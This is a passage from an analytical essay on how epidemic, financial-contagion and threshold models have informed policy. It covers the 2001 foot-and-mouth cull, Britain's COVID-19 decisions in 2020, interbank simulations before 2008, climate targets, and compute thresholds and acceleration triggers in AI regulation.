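Most of the checks in the last section take weeks, but a government in an emergency may have only days. In March 2001 British officials set a new slaughter policy two days after epidemiologists warned that the foot-and-mouth epidemic would keep growing exponentially. Critics have blamed models for that decision, for Britain's handling of COVID-19 in March 2020, and for complacency about the banks before the 2008 crash. A model can mislead through its inputs, its structure or the way officials use it, and more than one of these went wrong in each case.

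### The cull of neighbouring farms, 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a very contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. It kills few adult animals, but a country that has it loses much of its export trade. Vets confirmed it at an Essex abattoir on 20 February 2001. The virus had already reached at least 57 farms, and it reached about 62 more before the government banned livestock movements three days later, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The traditional response was to slaughter all susceptible animals on infected farms and any others that had been in contact with them.

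In mid-March the agriculture ministry gave its data to research groups at Imperial College London and the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh. They applied the logic of the SIR model to farms instead of people. The Cambridge and Edinburgh researchers calculated the rate at which farm i infects farm j as

rate = susceptibility of j × infectiousness of i × K(distance)

Susceptibility and infectiousness rise with the number of cattle and sheep on each farm, and K falls as the farms get further apart. Imperial's first model was cruder. The team fitted it to the number of cases over time but not to where they occurred, according to Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007) in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*. Ferguson had helped build that model, and the paper calls the estimation methods of 2001 "relatively ad-hoc". Both groups treated a farm as a single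 unit, so all its animals became infectious together.

On 21 March epidemiologists warned that the epidemic could reach about 1,000 cases a day by mid-May in the worst case. Eight days later, more data and a refined model had lowered the worst case to about 400. The Imperial team predicted that three quarters of the farms in affected areas would lose their animals if nothing changed, compared with a fifth if vets slaughtered infected farms within 24 hours and neighbouring farms within 48. The main evidence for including the neighbours was that 17 per cent of farms within 1.5 km of an infected farm later caught the disease. The team thought it too risky to wait for symptoms, because patrolling vets would miss some cases. But at the 17 per cent rate, a cull would kill the animals on about six neighbouring farms for every one that would have caught the disease.

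The government announced the 24-hour and 48-hour targets on 23 March, and they took effect on 27 March. Newly confirmed cases peaked on 30 March by the National Audit Office's count, and the last came on 30 September. The disease infected 2,026 farms, and vets culled animals on more than 8,000 others. The National Audit Office counts more than six million animals slaughtered, over four million of them to control the disease. The other two million or so were healthy animals that farmers could not move or look after properly under the movement ban. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) gives a total of about ten million. Part of the gap may be newborn lambs and calves, many of which the official count left out.

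Kitching and colleagues say that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the culling policy and call the episode a warning of how people can abuse models "in the interests of scientific opportunism". Paul Kitching was one of two foot-and-mouth specialists from the Pirbright laboratory on the government's science group. The other, Alex Donaldson, recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the group and that the two specialists were often spectators (Donaldson 2016, in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*).

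The critics' best evidence is the order of events. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, found that the movement ban and the traditional slaughter had brought the spread under control seven days before the cull of neighbours began. A review quoted by Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013), in *Wrong, but Useful*, dates the peak of new infections to between 19 and 21 March. If that dating is right, the cull of neighbours cannot have caused the initial decline, and the epidemic was already at or past its peak on the day the modellers gave their warning. Nobody could have known this at the time, because farmers report the disease only some days after it arrives.

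David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, later showed a parliamentary committee how closely the epidemic had followed Imperial's forecast. The forecast assumed that vets would meet both targets. According to the National Audit Office, they met the 24-hour target on 51 per cent of infected farms after 27 March, and the 48-hour target on only 45 per cent of the neighbouring farms they culled. Cases nevertheless fell faster at first than forecast, so something other than the culls was also reducing infections, probably the earlier measures. The good match is therefore weak evidence for the model.

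The critics also thought the biology was wrong. Donaldson says the Imperial model ignored the species on each farm, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how easily they catch it. It also assumed that a whole herd became infectious at once, at the maximum level, and stayed that way until slaughter.

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows why this matters. Suppose a herd gives off virus for ten days before slaughter. If it gives off the same amount every day, vets who act at the first signs on day five prevent only half of the total. If the amount doubles each day as the virus spreads through the herd, they prevent 97 per cent. In the first case, waiting for symptoms is dangerous and it makes sense to kill the neighbours' animals at once. In the second, watching them closely is enough, provided that the signs are visible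 and there are enough vets. Donaldson recommended close inspection for cattle, which show obvious symptoms, but accepted culling for exposed sheep, which often do not. Britain was also short of vets in March, which is the best practical argument for the government's simpler rule.

In their 2009 defence, *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, the modellers Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues simulated the epidemic under different policies towards neighbouring farms and kept the other controls unchanged.

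| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing animals (average) | 95% range | Length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual epidemic | 10,598 | | 220 |
| No cull | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Cull aimed at the lowest-risk farms | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Cull of farms chosen at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |

On these figures the cull saved about 2,500 farms, even though vets tended to choose small sheep farms with a low risk of infection. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 farms. They accept that only a few per cent of the farms culled in advance may have had the disease. The cull still helps in their model because removing uninfected farms leaves fewer for the virus to infect.

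The defence has weaknesses. The actual total lies well inside the range simulated without a cull, so the epidemic could have ended at that size by chance even without one. The simulations also use an adapted version of the 2001 model that still treats each farm as a unit, so they can't test the assumption the vets objected to.

The accuracy of this type of model is also debatable. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) compared a similar model's predictions with what happened to every farm. The model put 92 per cent of farms in the right category, but only about 6 per cent of the country's livestock farms lost animals in these culls, so a forecast that no farm would be affected would have scored about 94 per cent. The model identified between 5 and 15 per cent of the farms that reported the disease. Two runs of the same model agreed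 about as rarely on which farms would report it, so most of the error comes from chance. Such a model may predict the course of an epidemic in a region, but it can't identify the particular farms that need culling.

The 2009 simulations also have a threshold level of transmission between farms, above which killing neighbours' animals reduces the losses and below which it adds to them. For outbreaks that start in Devon, the cull lowers the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469. In Surrey it raises the loss from 30 to 32. A strict cull was therefore justified in the model for some counties and not for others, but the government began with one rule for the whole country, which it relaxed for some cattle and rare breeds on 26 April.

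The inputs were partly at fault, since nobody had measured how this strain spread and the farm census was out of date. The whole-farm assumption was a structural error, though its effect on the case for the cull is still disputed. Officials' use of the models is easier to criticise. Farmers Weekly's *Broad backing, but key questions unanswered* reports that Iain Anderson, who led the official inquiry, could find no clear account of how the government decided on the cull. Without one, nobody can check whether ministers knew how uncertain the models were.

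### Britain in March 2020

Britain had planned for pandemic influenza, which spreads too quickly for most governments to stop. Officials therefore expected to slow the new coronavirus so that hospitals could cope with a single wave. On 13 March 2020 Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the BBC that the aim was to lower and broaden the peak, without suppressing it completely, and to build up "some kind of herd immunity". He said about 60 per cent of people would need to catch the virus, which is the threshold that simple models give for an R0 of 2.5.

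Matt Hancock, the health secretary, wrote two days later that herd immunity was not the goal. His statement made little difference to the likely number of deaths, because an epidemic that a government only slows will continue until enough people are immune. Sixty per cent of the British population is about 40 million people, and at the 0.9 per cent fatality rate that Imperial College was using, about 360,000 of them would die. Officials hoped to reduce the number by shielding the old and the sick, but they had no tested way to do so.

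Epidemic models gave SAGE, the government's advisory group, an argument against suppression, which leaves most people susceptible to a second wave. The minutes for 13 March record that SAGE's members unanimously expected a second peak after complete suppression, and a second wave did come that winter. But the argument leaves out what a country can do with the time suppression gains. By June a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among ventilated patients by about a third, and vaccinations began in December. In a model with a fixed death rate, an infection in April 2021 is as dangerous as one in April 2020, but in reality it was much less dangerous, above all for old people, who were vaccinated first.

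Officials also misjudged the timing. On 10 March SAGE thought Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy and 10 to 14 weeks from its peak if the government did nothing. Judging by deaths, Britain was only about two weeks behind Italy. Most people with mild symptoms never got a test, so the case counts were low and out of date, and SAGE still believed on 16 March that infections were doubling every five or six days. Later estimates put the doubling time before the restrictions at about three days.

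The error was large enough to change the decision. Suppose COVID-19 patients fill one thirty-second of the intensive care beds. The beds will be full after five doublings, which take about four weeks if the doubling time is five and a half days, but only 15 days if it is three. Restrictions take two or three weeks to reduce the number of patients in intensive care. A government that assumes the longer doubling time will think it can wait, when it may already be too late if the true doubling time is three days.

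On 16 March 2020, Imperial College published Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues. Report 9 assumed an R0 of 2.4 and estimated that, if nobody did anything, 81 per cent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and 510,000 would die. Its simulation is very detailed, but multiplying the population by the share infected and the fatality rate among them gives nearly the same number of deaths. Great Britain has about 65 million people, and 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 is about 470,000.

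The figure of 510,000 deaths applied only if neither the government nor the public changed their behaviour, which the report itself called unlikely. If the government isolated cases, quarantined their households and asked older people to reduce their contacts, the report estimated about 250,000 deaths, with demand for intensive care at eight times the number of beds. If the government suppressed the epidemic with stronger measures, switched on and off as admissions rose and fell, the estimates ranged from several thousand to some tens of thousands of deaths. Those measures would have to be in force about two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

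Report 9 estimated that twice as many patients would need intensive care as earlier planning had assumed. The team had raised the figure after seeing data from Italy and British hospitals. Correcting this input made the plan to slow a single wave untenable. Downing Street officials had reached the same conclusion over the weekend before publication, so Report 9 was only one of several reasons for the change in policy. On 16 March Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and the lockdown followed on 23 March. Daily deaths peaked on 8 April.

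Baroness Hallett's public inquiry reported on these decisions in November 2025. It found that all four of the UK's governments had often done "too little, too late", and that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025)). The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that ministers might have avoided a lockdown if they had introduced voluntary steps before 16 March, such as isolating people with symptoms and their households. The inquiry also estimated that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July, or 48 per cent of first-wave deaths there, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown,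 inquiry finds*.

The figure of 23,000 is itself a model result. It matches a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial, who estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95 per cent range for the second number was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The estimate also depends on how fast infections grew in the week before lockdown. If they had still been doubling every three days, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80 per cent of the deaths. A reduction of 48 per cent means that infections only about doubled that week, presumably because many people were already staying at home. It is hard to doubt that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives, but the number is much less certain than the headlines suggested.

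Critics of the lockdown models point to this voluntary change. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. Sweden had no British-style lockdown, and its first wave also peaked in April. Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths is equivalent to about 80,000 in a population the size of Sweden's, but fewer than 6,000 Swedes had died by the end of July. The critics conclude that the models left out people's ability to protect themselves and so greatly exaggerated how much compulsion was needed.

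The comparison with Sweden shows that a figure assuming no change in behaviour is a poor forecast. Swedes reduced their contacts, and the government banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to distance learning, so the comparison does not show that the figure was wrong under that assumption. Sweden's death rate was also several times higher than that of Norway or Denmark, which acted earlier and more strictly.

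The critics have a stronger case against the models used afterwards to show that lockdowns had worked. In a June 2020 paper in *Nature*, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial credited lockdowns with most of the fall in transmission in 11 European countries. Their model allowed transmission to change only when a government introduced a measure, so it counted any voluntary change in behaviour as the effect of some measure. For Sweden, it attributed a similar fall mostly to a ban on public events, which seemed to have had little effect elsewhere. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues objected in the same journal that the model was flexible enough to explain the data in several ways. The low herd immunity estimates had the same problem.

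Report 9 also states that it does not consider the ethical or economic implications of suppression. That omission was reasonable for epidemiologists, but it left ministers with detailed estimates of the benefits of suppression and hardly any of its harms. Critics are right that a model like this cannot show that a lockdown does more good than harm.

Report 9's other numbers are poor evidence that it was alarmist. Its assumed death rate of 0.9 per cent was close to later estimates for England's first wave. It assumed the epidemic would grow more slowly than it did, and its estimates of deaths under suppression were far too low, as the CovidSim sensitivity study also found. The virus has killed about 230,000 people in the UK, despite three national lockdowns in England.

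Faulty inputs did the most harm in the first half of March, because stale data made the epidemic look slower than it was. The argument about a second peak had a structural fault: it ignored the value of gaining time. Journalists and politicians then misused Report 9 by quoting 510,000 deaths as a forecast, which made it easy to dismiss the whole report later, when far fewer people had died.

### Contagion between banks before 2008

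Banks lend to each other, so the failure of one can cause losses at others. From the late 1990s, researchers at central banks simulated how far such failures might spread. They tabulated how much each bank had lent to every other, assumed that one bank suddenly failed, and subtracted the resulting losses from its lenders' capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Any lender whose losses exceeded its capital failed too, and the researchers repeated the calculation until no more banks failed. The procedure resembles the climate network of coupled elements, except that the simulated banks cannot recover or react.

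Most of the studies found little danger. Craig Furfine of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, concluded that overnight loans between American banks were too small for one failure to bring down many others. Christian Upper and Andreas Worms found more risk in Germany, where one failure could, in the worst case, bring down banks holding 15 per cent of the banking system's assets. Upper (2011) reviewed this work in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and found that contagion appeared unlikely but could destroy a substantial part of the banking system if it occurred.

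Upper (2007) reached the same conclusion in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, an earlier version of the review. The BIS published it on 22 August 2007, 13 days after the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds and banks around the world became reluctant to lend to each other. Many economists date the start of the financial crisis to that event.

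The reassuring result follows largely from the set-up. A lender fails only if

loan × share lost > capital

Suppose a bank has 100 in assets and 4 in capital, and recovers 60 per cent of a loan to a failed borrower. It fails only if the loan was more than 10, or two and a half times its capital. Since 1991 international guidelines had advised against lending any single customer more than a quarter of a bank's capital, although many countries exempted short loans between banks. If a bank kept to that limit, no single borrower's failure could bring it down, even if it recovered nothing.

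Gaps in the data also tended to make the system look safer. Supervisors often knew only each bank's total lending to other banks, so researchers estimated the individual loans by spreading the lending as evenly as possible, which made each loan small. When Paolo Mistrulli of the Bank of Italy compared this method with actual Italian data, he found that it usually understated contagion but overstated it in some circumstances.

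The most serious omission was how banks and their lenders behave when they are frightened. In a fire sale, a bank that needs cash sells securities, which lowers their price and causes losses at every other bank that holds them. Lenders may also refuse to renew short-term loans to a solvent bank, forcing it to sell too.

Suppose the bank in the example had lent 5 to the failed borrower. It loses 2 and survives with half its capital. But it also holds 30 in securities of the kind other banks are now selling, and a 5 per cent fall in their price costs it another 1.5. Its own lenders then withdraw 10, so it has to sell about 11 in loans at a 10 per cent discount, losing 1.1 more. Its losses total 4.6, more than its capital of 4, so it fails. It could have absorbed any two of these losses. A simulation that includes only the first would show it as safe.

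This is close to how the crisis spread after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Direct losses on loans to Lehman brought down few other institutions. But the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, had about 1 per cent of its assets in Lehman's debt, enough to push the value of its shares below a dollar. Investors tried to withdraw about 40 billion dollars from it within two days and hundreds of billions from similar funds over the next weeks, which cut off a major source of short-term funding for banks and companies. In Britain, Northern Rock had lost its funding a year earlier without any other bank defaulting on it. Gabrieli et al., in *Cross border interbank contagion in the european banking sector*, write that Lehman's default revealed how important both direct and indirect links between banks were for contagion.

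Economists already knew about these mechanisms. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. In 2005 Rodrigo Cifuentes, Gianluigi Ferrucci and Hyun Song Shin used a network model to show that forced sales can spread failures widely even when banks' direct loans to each other are modest. Most of the simulations that used real data left these mechanisms out, because loans are easier to measure than the reactions of frightened lenders. Upper warned in his review that the simulations relied on very strong assumptions. He judged that they could perhaps identify banks whose failure would be dangerous, but were poorly suited to stress tests or to choosing policies in a crisis because they did not describe behaviour.

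The influence of these models on governments is harder to establish than in the other two cases. No minister appears to have cancelled a rule because of one. Supervisors before 2008 mostly looked at each bank separately, and the simulations gave them little reason to do otherwise. The International Monetary Fund was confident for a different reason, suggesting in 2006 that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing their credit risk on to a wider range of investors. The fault in the simulations was mainly structural. Their answer to the narrow question of direct losses may well have been right, since such losses did cause few failures in 2008, but a reader could easily take it as a conclusion about contagion in general.

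After the crisis, regulators added rules aimed at the missing mechanisms. Under Basel III, the international agreement of 2010, banks must hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and must fund long-term lending from more stable sources. The agreement also raised capital requirements and added an extra amount for the largest banks. Since 2019, international standards have limited most loans to a single borrower to 25 per cent of a bank's core capital, and loans between the largest banks to 15 per cent. Central banks have also begun to include fire sales and funding losses in their stress tests.

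The new rules also make assumptions about how quickly customers withdraw money. In March 2023, customers withdrew 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. American regulators had exempted banks of its kind from the full 30-day requirement, but withdrawals that fast would be a problem for any rule based on periods of a month or more.

### What lists of failures leave out

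The bank simulations were wrongly reassuring, while critics say the foot-and-mouth and lockdown models raised false alarms. False reassurance is obvious once the system collapses. But when a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or the action may have worked. That is why people still argue about the foot-and-mouth cull after 25 years, while hardly anyone defends the bank simulations as a guide to the risk of a crisis.

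A list of failures also doesn't show how often models fail, because few people write inquiries into decisions that went well. The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic included a fairly successful forecast. On 11 March 2001, the agriculture minister said in an interview that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day, ministry scientists reported internally that there might be between 1,000 and 2,000 cases, and the final number was 2,026, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*. The ministry's own epidemiologists used a model called Interspread every day during the outbreak, and a minister told Parliament in 2002 that it had accurately predicted the epidemic's final size (Hansard's *Foot and mouth*). He was defending his department, but the inquiry's figures broadly support him.

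## How a model's output becomes a number in a rule

Threshold models helped persuade governments that warming and AI needed limits, but almost none of the numbers in those limits came from the models. The temperature targets came from rough estimates of past climates, followed by diplomatic negotiation. Legislators based the computing thresholds in AI law on the size of the largest systems at the time of drafting. AI companies use terms from takeoff models to describe their triggers for automated research, but they don't take the trigger levels from the point at which growth in those models becomes runaway.

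### Two degrees, then one and a half

The economist William Nordhaus was the first to suggest 2 °C. In papers of 1975 and 1977, he proposed keeping the climate within its normal long-term range, and thought that 2 or 3 °C above the temperature of the time would take it outside anything in the last several hundred thousand years. He cited no data and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) traced the number's history in *Three views of two degrees* and learned that Nordhaus had since forgotten proposing it.

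In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases gave the 2 °C figure a different meaning, warning that the risks of grave damage to ecosystems, and of nonlinear responses, would grow rapidly above it. Five years later the German Advisory Council on Global Change calculated a limit. It estimated that the global average temperature had stayed between 10.4 and 16.1 °C for roughly the last 800,000 years, and added half a degree of tolerance at each end. The resulting ceiling of 16.6 °C was 1.3 °C above the 1995 temperature. The planet had already warmed by 0.7 °C, so the limit was 2 °C above the pre-industrial level.

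The half degree was a judgement. Without it, the same sum gives a limit of 1.5 °C, and with a full degree it gives 2.5 °C.

The European Union adopted a 2 °C warming target in 1996. In 2009 the G8 governments and the Copenhagen Accord endorsed what they called "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. Jaeger and Jaeger say that no IPCC report had discussed the target since 1990. Politicians thought they were following the scientists, who treated the target as a political matter.

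Tipping points became a justification for the 2 °C limit only after the limit existed, and they fitted it badly. One assessment that Jaeger and Jaeger discuss suggested that the Atlantic overturning would survive if warming stayed below 2.5 °C, although experts' estimates of the chance of a collapse this century ran from 0 to 80 per cent. Evidence about past sea levels pointed to a limit far below 2 °C. Cost-benefit analysis did not settle the limit either. Nordhaus's later model put the optimum at about 3.5 °C, while Jaeger and Jaeger could draw curves consistent with the British government's Stern review that put it near 2 °C.

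The 1.5 °C target has a more openly political origin. According to Forster, in *1.5°C*, small island states were asking for it at Copenhagen in 2009, before scientists had fully assessed what was safe. In 2015, a UN expert dialogue reported that governments should see 2 °C as a line to defend, not as a safe level. Even so, the appearance of 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement that December took academics almost completely by surprise, as the climate scientist Myles Allen, who was among them, recalled in a lecture (Allen, 2023). *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes how the IPCC later endorsed the target in a special report that governments had requested.

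That 2018 report compared a world at 1.5 °C with one at 2 °C. It found, for example, that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5 °C and more than 99 per cent at 2 °C. The comparison is a good reason to prefer 1.5 °C to 2 °C, but it does not show that anything special happens at 1.5 °C. For some islands, 1.5 °C is closer to a real limit. In Islands Business' *Is 1.5C still realistic?*, the chair of their alliance called it "our red line", meaning the level beyond which the sea and storms will overwhelm many of them.

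Many people have since come to see the target as a tipping point for the whole planet. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which people at the UN climate talks often confused negotiated targets with tipping points. They also found the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" in common use. Scientists have added to the confusion. A widely cited 2022 review was titled *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, but its results did not single out 1.5 °C. It concluded that the world might already have passed five tipping points and that the risk would keep growing with further warming.

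### Counting operations

AI law uses a number that is much easier to measure. Training an AI system takes a very large number of additions and multiplications, called operations, which the developer can count.

| Measure | Operations used in training | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training and safety tests |
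| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports |

The European Commission explained that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations captured the most advanced systems of the time, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the negotiators set the threshold just below it. The American order was issued without an explanation of its threshold, which was about five times the estimate for GPT-4. No system was known to have reached it, so it would apply only to the next generation. President Trump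 revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws kept its threshold.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers use more computation. In their fit, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent, whether the starting point is 10²² operations or 10²⁵, so the trend contains no threshold. Regulators relied on it to conclude that bigger systems are usually more capable, but had to choose the threshold themselves.

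The link between size and capability has since weakened. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a result that took 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. In an early example, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its V3 model matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold. Reasoning models also get part of their ability from computation they do while answering, which none of these laws count.

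Meanwhile, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations no longer distinguishes the leaders. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 systems above it by the middle of 2025.

These changes call for opposite corrections to the threshold, depending on the law's purpose. A law meant to watch the most advanced systems should raise its threshold as those systems grow. The EU's Act fits this purpose, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. If the law is instead meant to catch any system that could cause a particular harm, the threshold should fall, since the same ability takes less computation each year. SB 53 fits this second purpose, because it defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. Yet the EU's threshold is lower than California's.

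Takeoff models avoid the problem by using effective compute, which includes software efficiency. A law could do the same in principle. But estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, so the correction over three years could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, and a company and its regulator would argue over the figure. The laws instead use a cruder quantity that both sides can measure.

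The main argument for keeping the thresholds, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made in 2024, is that training computation is the best available first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it against chips and bills. They would use it only to decide which systems deserve a closer look, and would base the choice of safeguards on tests of what the system can do. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, replied that year that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

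The laws already include some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a smaller system on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. A company whose system is above the threshold can argue that the system is not dangerous. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered smaller systems trained on a larger system's output ("distilled" systems) if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

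The number is a first filter, so it is acceptable for it to catch some harmless systems, whose developers then have to do some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous system is worse, and the revenue condition makes that more likely, because a small company with an efficient method can escape the main duties even if its system passes 10²⁶.

### Triggers for automated AI research

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a system could cause a catastrophe. The state sets the first number and the companies choose the rest. Several of them had already written triggers for AI that speeds up AI research:

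| Text | Trigger | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | Two years of progress in one | 2018–2024 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "Critical" level | A new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months, or a superhuman research agent | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | AI progress that AI has made substantially faster | Historical rates |

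Davidson and Forethought also use the idea of fitting years of progress into one, but none of the triggers uses the threshold in their equations, a returns parameter r of 1. Forethought's headline forecast did not need a runaway, and progress can double in speed without one. Speed is still sensible to measure because, whatever causes it, it determines how much time everyone else has to react. But no model produces a twofold or fivefold speedup as the point at which the danger begins.

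The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' progress in one meant roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a year. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace used a later baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year in that period, the starting rate in Thomas Kwa's model, doubling the pace would give 13 × 13, or 169-fold, far short of 1,000. Reaching 1,000-fold would require 2.7 times the baseline pace. The conversion is rough, because METR measured the models' abilities and not their effective compute, but the same doubling could meet the trigger on one baseline and miss it on the other.

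Another drawback of OpenAI's measure of speed is that it is a lagging indicator, as the company's framework acknowledges. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before anyone declared the trigger met, the company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Presumably that is why the framework also includes the superhuman research agent, which a test might detect earlier. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so recognizing the level late would delay the halt.

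Companies can also rewrite their triggers. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its earlier promise not to train a more capable system without adequate safeguards. The argument for the change was that one company stopping alone would achieve little while others continued. That argument is reasonable, but it applies to every voluntary limit, and most strongly when the limit is supposed to constrain a company.

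Some American politicians want the law to set its threshold earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists. Listing precursors is one answer to the problem of late detection, but traits that appear early are more likely to be present in systems that people already use. A critical article in the magazine Reason made this objection in its title, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

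### What a line is good for when nature has none

Jaeger and Jaeger defend the 2 °C target without claiming that anything tips there. They ask us to imagine a dozen strangers who will each win a million dollars if they all meet in Paris at noon on Sunday, but cannot talk to each other beforehand. Most would go to the Eiffel Tower. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious meeting place a focal point. A speed limit works similarly. Many European cities chose 50 km/h. No study shows that 50 is safer than 47 by some special margin, but drivers and police know the number, and the city can change it if there are too many accidents.

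Targets with obvious numbers let people act without negotiating every step. Governments have turned 1.5 °C into dates that a steel company or an electricity regulator can use, such as net zero emissions by 2050. A round number is also harder to haggle over, because a minister who wants 1.6 °C has to explain why it should not then be 1.7 °C. Germany's original limit of 50 weekly Covid cases per 100,000 people was based on how many contacts health offices could trace. By April 2021, the coalition parties were bargaining over the limit for closing schools with no natural stopping place, and they moved it from 200 in the draft law to 165.

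A line also has to be easy to check. A developer can usually tell before starting a training run whether it will exceed 10²⁶ operations. Warming is harder to check. The first year with an average temperature more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level was 2024 (Milkoreit and Willcock, 2025, *Governance of Earth system tipping points*), but that did not count as a breach of the Paris goal, which refers to long-term warming. The IPCC uses 20-year averages, so confirmation from measurements alone comes about a decade late. Acceleration triggers are harder still to check. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether a trigger set at 2 has been crossed.

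Another drawback of a fixed threshold is that people may assume everything below it is safe. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this reason in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier AI bill, which covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He warned of a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised systems might prove just as dangerous.

Others will arrange to stay just under the threshold. Many French labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, and in 2016 the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed that far more French firms have 49 employees than 50. An AI developer could likewise stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and put the remaining effort into distillation or longer reasoning when the model answers. This is a smaller problem for the temperature target, because no single country can hold the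 world's temperature just below a limit.

A target can also encourage fatalism once it is passed. If people believe that catastrophe begins at 1.5 °C, they may see little point in stopping at 1.6 °C. Jaeger and Jaeger anticipated this in 2010, when they already thought the world quite likely to pass 2 °C. They wrote that overshooting is no argument against a target, just as speeding is no argument against a speed limit, but that answer works only if people understand the target as that kind of limit.

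### The dispute over tipping points

Kopp and colleagues think the language of tipping points has prevented that understanding. They object that scientists have not defined "tipping point" well, that the term does not prompt people to act, and that it is a poor basis for targets. They do not deny that ice sheets could collapse or that the Atlantic overturning could stop.

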